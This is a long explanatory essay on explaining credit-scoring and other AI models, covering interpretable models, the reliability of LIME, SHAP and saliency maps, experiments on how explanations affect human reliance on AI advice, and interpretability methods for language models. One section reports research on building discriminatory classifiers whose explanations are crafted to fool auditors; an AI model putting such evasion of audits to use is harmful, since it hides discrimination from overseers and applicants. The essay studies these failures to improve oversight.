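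- In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more.

The COMPAS example shows that courts don't need a secret model, but it provides little evidence about how rule lists compare with deep networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The FICO result is better evidence for a lender, though it comes from a single data set.

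Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many models fit them almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This is plausible for loans, where chance events such as illness limit how well any model can predict repayment. But it doesn't guarantee that a good simple model exists for a given problem.

Finding the simple model can take a lot of computing. The algorithm behind the three-rule list looks for the list that minimises

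share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list of rules could take longer than the age of the universe, but the algorithm can prove that most lists aren't worth checking. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin proposed that lawmakers ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version of the proposal would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Even this would go further than the European expert group, which asked developers only whether they had tried a simple model.

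### Later comparisons on tabular data

More recent tests mostly support Rudin on tabular data, but the type of interpretable model matters a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven data sets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Logistic regression came close to XGBoost, an opaque model made of many decision trees, on some data sets but did much worse on others. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.36, while XGBoost scored 0.97 and a single decision tree scored 0.93. A lender that tried only logistic regression could wrongly conclude that it needed an opaque model.

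*XNNTab* presents a new neural network designed to be interpretable. Its performance was within 0.01 of an ordinary neural network's on all seven data sets, and it trailed XGBoost on six of them by 0.004 to 0.064.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) measures how much predictive performance a model loses when it is kept short. Krishnamoorthy's method limits the number of patterns and factors a model may contain, and he tested it on 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial. He measured performance by AUC, which for a lender is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. On average, the short models came within 1.4 percentage points of the best opaque tree models, with 14 to 28 times fewer components. They did worse when the outcome depended on combinations of three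 or more factors.

A lender would have to decide whether to accept the 1.4-point loss of accuracy. With many thousands of loans, even a small loss costs money and leads to more wrong refusals. But the lender would avoid the cost of producing and defending post-hoc explanations, and its staff could more easily spot faults like the asthma pattern.

Krishnamoorthy found that another interpretable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), was slightly more accurate than his own. An EBM learns a separate curve for each factor and a table for some pairs of factors, then adds up the results. The loan rule works the same way on a tiny scale, but a real EBM can be far larger. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* classes EBMs as decomposable but not simulatable, meaning that a person can understand each curve but not the whole model at once. An EBM can still give an applicant the exact points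 for each factor.

The same benchmark compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into classes, such as borrowers who repay and borrowers who default. The properties of a data set didn't reliably predict which method would perform best, so a lender has to try several. Methods that aim for the shortest possible model took much longer to train.

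According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), models made of many decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, and additive models such as EBMs remain competitive with neural networks, especially on small data sets. Additive models perform worse when the result depends mainly on complicated combinations of factors.

### Images and language

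The case for interpretable models is much weaker for images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so even a short rule list about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far better at such tasks and proposes building some interpretability into the network. She describes a bird classifier that compares parts of a photo with typical examples from its training data, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on.

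The model uses the comparisons to calculate its output, which is an advantage over a post-hoc explanation. But a deep network still calculates how similar two birds' heads are, and a user can't see whether the result depends on the shape of the beak or the lighting.

Nobody has an interpretable substitute for a large language model, because no short list of rules can answer a customer's question or summarise a letter from an employer. But a lender can use the language model only to extract the applicant's debts, payment history and starting date from documents, while an interpretable model calculates the score. The applicant can then check each fact and each deduction.

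## How accurate are these explanations?

An explanation can add up correctly and still misdescribe the model. This is hard to test because people don't know the correct explanation for a network they can't read. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for indirect signs of error, such as an explanation that stays the same after the model has changed completely.

### Explanations of scrambled networks

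For images, an explanation is often a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered most to the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change substantially.

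Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers scrambled. The plain gradient and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signs of its attributions changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been scrambled, and a viewer could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

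In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The methods that failed behaved much like an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

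*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the task. It uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful for some tasks. But a map that doesn't change when the model changes can't help anyone find a fault in the model.

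### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards refusal under one method and against refusal under another.

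The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on four data sets. The methods disagreed more about text than about tabular data. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. The methods also disagreed more about German loan applicants, with 20 factors per person, than about American defendants, with seven. When the researchers divided photos into large regions, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed on about 95% of the top regions. But the gradient-based methods, which rank single pixels, disagreed strongly, and the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

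As in the loan example, methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. The bigger problem is how people choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Choosing by intuition is a bad way to find faults, because people would first reject surprising patterns, such as the lower risk for asthma patients.

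Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. The group is small, but these answers give little reason to think that practitioners had a reliable procedure.

### When the same method changes its answer

LIME can disagree with itself. It usually can't try every variant of an applicant, so it draws a random sample, and a second run draws a different one. Suppose that it draws only three variants of the refused loan applicant. With so few cases, a linear formula fits them perfectly, but the result depends on the draw:

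| Problems removed in the three variants | Debt | Missed payments | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt; missed payments; short time in job | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Debt and missed payments together; missed payments; short time in job | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Debt is the main reason in the first run and missed payments in the second. Sovrano and colleagues gave LIME one out of five for stability because of this randomness, though the score is an expert rating, not a measurement. A larger sample largely fixes the problem. Krishna and colleagues added variants until the explanations barely changed, and settled on 3,000 for tabular data. Someone still has to choose how to weight the variants, whatever the sample size.

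Retraining a model can also change the explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that the ranking of factors by importance was unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets when they retrained the same kind of model from a different random seed. This happens when factors are closely correlated, such as income and the debt-to-income ratio. One version of the model may rely more on income and the next more on the ratio, with similar accuracy.

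One paper proves that no ranking of correlated factors can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every factor). If retraining changes how a model uses the factors, a faithful ranking must change too. The paper's remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cut ranking reversals to below 1%. The average reports a tie where factors are interchangeable.

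An average across models is useful to someone studying which factors generally predict repayment. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because it may not describe the model that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues say that the reason in an American credit notice can amount to a coin flip. This is a little overstated, since each notice may accurately describe the lender's model. But the applicant shouldn't read the reason as a stable fact about their finances.

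### Explanations from an interested party

So far, everyone involved wanted the explanation to be right. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed what can happen when someone doesn't. They built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender on real data but had innocent-looking explanations. The table shows how often an unrelated factor replaced race or gender as the most important one:

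| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| American defendants (race) | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in American communities (race) | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants (gender) | 91% | 85% |

On test data, the classifiers built to deceive LIME made exactly the same decisions as classifiers that used only race or gender. Those built to deceive SHAP made the same decisions in 75% to 91% of cases. An auditor who relied on the explanations would have missed the discrimination, but comparing the decisions for real men and women would have exposed it.

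A lender may not even need to tamper with its model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that ordinary technical choices give it plenty of room to pick a convenient explanation. A developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation, but a bank facing a complaint would prefer one that is hard to contest. It has four main choices:

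- The explanation method. Four standard methods gave clearly different accounts of one prediction about a person's income.
- The method's settings, such as how LIME weights its variants.
- The model itself. On a diabetes data set, a linear model and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions. Their SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient about whom they agreed.
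- The comparison group. In a constructed example, comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole population moved almost all the credit from one factor to another.

The provider of a counterfactual explanation can also choose which one to give. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit data set. Even if all of them are true, the bank can choose the one least likely to lead to a complaint.

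Bordt and colleagues advise that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. This is good advice for a regulator, but it doesn't help an applicant, who usually has no access to the model and needs some reason to contest.

They also argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. This is persuasive for attributions, because there are several defensible ways to divide a shortfall, but less so for a specific claim such as "without the missed payments, you would have scored 650", which anyone with the model can check. A bank could commit to one method and comparison group before it sees any applications. It might still choose ones that suit it overall, but it could no longer change them for each complaint.

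### The impossibility result

An honest attribution can still fail to answer the question that a person brings to it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for questions about what would happen if a factor changed. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each factor's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.
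- The baseline includes cases outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
- The model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off. Moderately large neural networks are.

Suppose that two models use only debt. The applicant owes €20,000, and the baseline is a customer with no debt:

| Debt | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
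| €0 | 700 | 700 |
| €18,000 | 610 | 590 |
| €20,000 | 600 | 600 |

In both models, debt must get an attribution of −100, because nothing else explains the difference from the baseline. But paying off €2,000 raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B, so an applicant who knows only the attribution can't tell whether the payment would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is always possible under their assumptions. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that has both. So whatever rule someone uses to get from the attribution to an answer,

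sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity here is the lowest chance of a correct answer among models where the change has the effect in question, and specificity is the lowest chance among models where it doesn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than chance.

The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that SHAP misleads people about most real models, so the researchers also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods could tell whether a modest increase in a factor would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that factor at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

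Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment, but values close to zero don't establish that.

Several options remain despite the theorem. The attribution gives the right answer if the model is linear, and the gradient does for a tiny change. In other cases, a person with access to the model can query it. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries were enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moved the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how abruptly the output can change, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. But answering the question about paying off €2,000 takes only one extra query.

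### How well the repairs work

One reply to these findings is to calculate attributions exactly instead of estimating them. This removes sampling errors, and Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP top marks on two aspects of faithfulness on the condition that the values are exact. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example where exact values still mislead. A model has two yes-or-no inputs, and all four combinations are equally common:

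| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 (the case to explain) |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 |
| No | No | −0.5 |

When A is "yes", the output is 1 whatever B is, so only A matters here. SHAP starts from the average output, 0.75. Learning A before B raises the expected output to 1, a change of +0.25. Learning B before A raises it to 1.25, and learning A then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. SHAP averages A's two changes, so A gets a share of 0 and B gets the full 0.25.

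The calculation is correct, but it measures how much each fact shifts the average output, and the outputs for people with a different A affect that average. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such cases exist for every even number of inputs from four up. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes choosing a model's outputs to force this kind of result, so we can't infer from these examples how common the problem is in practice. Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing the average with a logical test of which inputs are enough to guarantee the output.

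A regulator could also prescribe a fixed baseline, which would make explanations comparable and stop lenders from choosing a convenient comparison group, but wouldn't make the attributions accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients. One generally did better, but both often performed close to guessing, and the researchers saw no way to know in advance which was right for a task. Testing the baseline is difficult too. A common test removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and measures how the output changes, but the software has to replace the removed inputs with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement strongly affects which explanation method scores best.

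Benchmarks for faithfulness have a similar weakness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures are easy to apply to a model that deducts 100 points for high debt, missed payments or both. Suppose that an applicant has both problems and the explanation names only debt:

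- Sufficiency asks whether the named factors alone produce the same result. Debt alone still costs 100 points, so the explanation gets the best possible mark.
- Comprehensiveness asks how much changes without the named factors. Without the debt, the missed payments still cost 100 points, so the explanation gets no credit.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people should choose the measure to suit the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs an explanation that passes the second test, which here would require naming both problems. But the purpose doesn't always determine every choice. When they examined a US bank's proposed method for selecting the reasons in credit notices, they could justify only some of the method's choices from the rules and aims of the notices.

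The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is more honest than publishing only the best result, but it doesn't show which measure to trust. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that most measures only compare methods with each other, because the correct attributions are unknown. It proposes unit tests, which check a method in simple cases where the correct attributions are known. These tests can expose a bad method, but a good result on a small test model doesn't guarantee that the method will be accurate on a lender's network.

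*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) found SHAP to be of some but limited use in an experiment on 116 internal features of a language model. The researchers altered the features and compared the effects with SHAP's predictions. The correlation was about 0.26 to 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, but there was no significant correlation for the direction of its effect. In the linear case, the weights of a simple model predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

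### What a careful user can conclude

Suppose that an auditor recalculates the refused applicant's Shapley values and gets −50 for debt, −40 for missed payments and −10 for the short time in the job. The auditor can conclude that debt had the largest average effect, compared with a clean record. That is a good reason to look at debt first. Other conclusions need a separate check:

| Tempting conclusion | Why it doesn't follow | How to check |
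|---|---|---|
| Clearing the debt would add 50 points | The true gain is 60, because a Shapley value is an average | Score the applicant without the debt |
| A factor with a share of zero has no influence | Its effects may cancel out, or the baseline may have the same value | Change the factor, alone and together with others |
| The model doesn't discriminate by gender | The lender may have chosen or manipulated the explanation | Compare decisions and error rates for real men and women |
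| Debt is what makes such applicants default | The values describe one model, and a retrained model may rank the factors differently | Retrain the model several times and study the causes of default separately |

All of these checks require access to the model or its records. An applicant with only the lender's letter can check the facts in it, such as the number of missed payments, but not how much they affected the score.

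## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps the person who gets it do something better. Under EU law, loan officers are supposed to notice when a score is wrong, and refused applicants are supposed to be able to contest it. Researchers have often tested whether explanations help people in the officer's position by giving volunteers a task, AI advice and sometimes an explanation. In several of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right. Explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes mainly when they made those mistakes easy to see.

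### Readable models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested whether being able to read a model protects people against its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the price it predicted. The formula used either two factors or eight. For ordinary flats, every group saw the same predictions.

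In the first experiment, people who could read the two-factor formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than people who got their prices from the hidden eight-factor version, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The formula priced the last flat, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

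The result was the same when the researchers divided all the prices by ten. They suspected that the weights were distracting people from the flat itself. In another experiment they told some participants that the flat was unusual, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the mistakes better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model.

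This doesn't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, since an auditor has far more time to study a model than someone pricing one flat after another. But a loan officer may know exactly how many points each factor took off an applicant's score and still not notice that the applicant is a freelancer, someone the model was never trained to score. A warning about freelancers would probably help the officer more than the weights would.

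### Explanations and the acceptance of advice

Several early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In such a case, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to follow the AI.

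Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who got the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the answer.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone.

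For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations helped people reject wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final decisions were no better. To benefit from doubting the advice, they still had to work out the right answer.

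These opposite effects can make an explanation look more useful for oversight than it is. Suppose the lender's model gives the right advice on 80 out of 100 applications, and officers either accept the advice or do the opposite:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| With explanations | 72 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 77 of 100 |

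In this invented case, explanations lead to more correct decisions even though the officers catch fewer of the model's mistakes. The lender would get even more correct decisions, 80, by always following the model. A lender checking whether its officers oversee the model should therefore count how often they reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice.

### Averages across many experiments

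In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

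What did matter was who was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was more accurate, people's involvement made the results worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from the same experiment show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

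Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an explanation can't replace expertise. That is a problem for credit scoring, because lenders usually buy a model in the hope that it predicts repayment better than their staff do.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read the studies and included 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35.

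This time, people gained more from AI help when it came with an explanation. This is the most favourable result for explanations so far, but it is weak evidence that they improve oversight. The comparison was with people working alone, so explanations could have produced the gain by making people accept more advice from an AI that was usually right, as in the loan table. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

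### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they have little reason to read it. This would account for many of the experiments in which explanations didn't help.

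They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, which is how often people accept the AI's suggestion when it is wrong. They varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the reward:

- Highlighting the AI's path on the maze reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no clear difference in the smaller ones, which people could more easily solve themselves.
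- Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. People had to trace it on the maze step by step.
- In one version, the path turned blue after the point where it wrongly went through a wall. Overreliance then fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

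The written and highlighted paths contained the same information, so the form of an explanation can determine whether people use it. But in the mazes, a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall also proves that the exit is right. Few real tasks allow such proof. For example, a list of factors behind a credit score doesn't prove that the applicant will default, however clearly the lender presents it.

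A loan officer can still use such a list to check for specific errors. If the list gives missed payments as the main reason, but the bank statements in the file show none, the officer has found a mistake in minutes. The lender could make this easier by showing each figure next to the document it came from. It could also flag unusual applications and ask officers for their own view before they see the score, since both measures helped in the experiments with flats.

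Vasconcelos and colleagues mention an earlier study in which measures that forced people to think led them to accept less wrong advice but also less right advice. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A lender that chose its software by asking loan officers which version they preferred might therefore choose one that made them worse at their job.

### Fluent justifications from language models

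A language model usually gives reasons for its answer without being asked, and the reasons are easy to read. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what these reasons do to 308 people answering difficult factual questions. The answers came from an AI and were correct for half of the questions each person saw. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with links to sources, with both or with neither:

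| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

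Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some people said they trusted an answer more simply because it had sources. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real and mostly accurate, but this trust would be a problem if the sources were bad. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer.

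People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it didn't (83.3%). In one case, the AI answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. This finding comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. It also suggests that more consistent explanations could make an AI's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

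People may also check reasoning less carefully when they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's verdict trusted it more and spotted fewer errors in its reasoning. This doesn't establish that agreement made them less careful, because missing an error would also have given them more reason to agree.

One remedy is to have the AI argue against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people, in groups of 25, answers to science problems that were too hard for most of them. Half of the answers were wrong. The figures below follow from the accuracy rates that the researchers report:

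| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support a slightly less negative conclusion, because arguments in favour of an answer raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. People made fewer mistakes when they heard both sides, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The groups were small, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

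Another remedy is to show people the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI to check factual claims and could open the documents behind its verdict with one click. They named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used them less when the AI also gave a written explanation, and returned to them mainly when the explanation seemed weak or wrong. A convincing explanation can therefore make people less likely to use the documents they need to check it.

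For a lender that uses a language model to summarise applications, this is a reason to link each statement to the payslip or bank record that supports it. The lender also has reason to be careful with a polished paragraph on why the applicant is a bad risk, because an officer who reads it first may never open the records.

### Explanations and contesting a decision

These experiments measured how well people did a task with an AI's help. None put people in the position of a refused loan applicant, or measured whether reasons or counterfactuals make a refusal seem fairer, help people understand it or help them overturn it. The results may not carry over to applicants, who know their own finances, have more at stake than a 50-cent bonus and can't ignore the AI's output, because the lender has already acted on it.

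How much an explanation helps should still depend partly on how hard it is to check. An applicant can compare the facts in a refusal letter with their bank statements, but needs access to the model to check how much those facts affected the score. A right to have someone rerun the case would help an applicant who doubts the stated effect more than a longer explanation would.

A good letter may also discourage people from asking questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who received a wrong answer without sources were likely to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it came with no explanation and 28% if it came with one. A well-written but false explanation of a refusal could discourage an applicant in the same way.

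Perceived fairness is a poor measure of whether explanations protect people, because a false reason can make a refusal seem fair. The lender would then get fewer complaints from people it had wrongly refused. A better experiment would include both correct and mistaken refusals, and test whether an explanation leads more of the wrongly refused people to complain and get the decision changed, without leading correctly refused people into disputes they would lose.

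## What can be learned about how a language model reaches its answers?

Suppose a loan officer uses a language model to read an applicant's letters and payslips, and the model recommends a refusal. If the officer asks why, the model will write a fluent explanation, but the explanation might not describe what led to the recommendation. To find out more, researchers can examine the model's internal computations while it produces an answer, or they can read the reasoning it writes before the answer and test whether that text leaves out something that affected the answer.

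### Why methods for a few named inputs don't carry over

LIME and SHAP divide a score among named inputs, such as debt and missed payments. A language model has no such list of inputs because it reads text as tokens, and a token often means nothing by itself. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The officer would learn nothing from an explanation that attributed part of a refusal to "h".

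Removing words from the input can also change its meaning. Without the "not", "I have not missed a payment" means the opposite, so the model would be assessing a different letter. A letter of 1,000 tokens also has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of present and absent tokens, far too many to compute exact Shapley values. Removing whole sentences is more manageable and can show which sentence mattered. But the output is a sequence of tokens rather than a single number. The model chooses each token based on the letter and everything it has written so far, so a 300-token recommendation results from 300 linked choices.

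Even a perfect list of the words that influenced a model's answer would leave out the steps between the prompt and the answer. For example, a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Such an attribution could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but not whether the model first identified Texas as the state or had memorised the sentence.

The steps a language model takes to reach an answer may not resemble the ones a person would take. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that learned a kind of addition by using Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves. Researchers understood the method only after the model had learned it. The paper reviews mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network by its internal components and what they compute.

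### How sparse autoencoders find features

While a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Studying the network's units, or neurons, one at a time works badly because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a tiny model uses two neurons for three concepts:

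| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 |
| Short time in job | −1 | −1 |

If the activations are (3, 0), the simplest reading is high debt with a strength of 3, but high debt at 5, missed payments at 2 and a short time in the job at 2 add up to the same activations. Someone who sees only the activations needs a reason to prefer one reading.

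A sparse autoencoder prefers the reading that uses less. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It handles each list of activations h in two steps:

1. It calculates a strength fᵢ for every feature in a large dictionary, and sets most of the strengths to zero.
2. It multiplies each feature's pattern, like a row in the table above, by its strength, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ.

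Training adjusts the patterns and the calculation of the strengths to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength. Both readings of (3, 0) reconstruct it perfectly, but their total strengths are 3 and 9, so the first reading has the lower penalty. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that penalising strength also biases the results, for example by making the strengths too small, and presents a sparse autoencoder that reduces this bias.

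Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find, so its features come without names. To name a feature, they collect the passages in which it is strongest, and a person or another language model describes what those passages have in common. The first description can be too narrow. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They found a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The feature was also active in a citation, where the model had to predict the year, 1995, in which volume 36 of a journal appeared.

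Researchers test a label by weakening or strengthening the feature it describes and seeing what the model writes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, although the researchers also found that a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operates at the same time.

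### From features to an account of one answer

An attribution graph links features into a diagram of the steps from a prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. They train a replacement for part of the model. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers that process the information at each token. The researchers replace the processing layers with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which predicts what those layers will output from what they receive. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.
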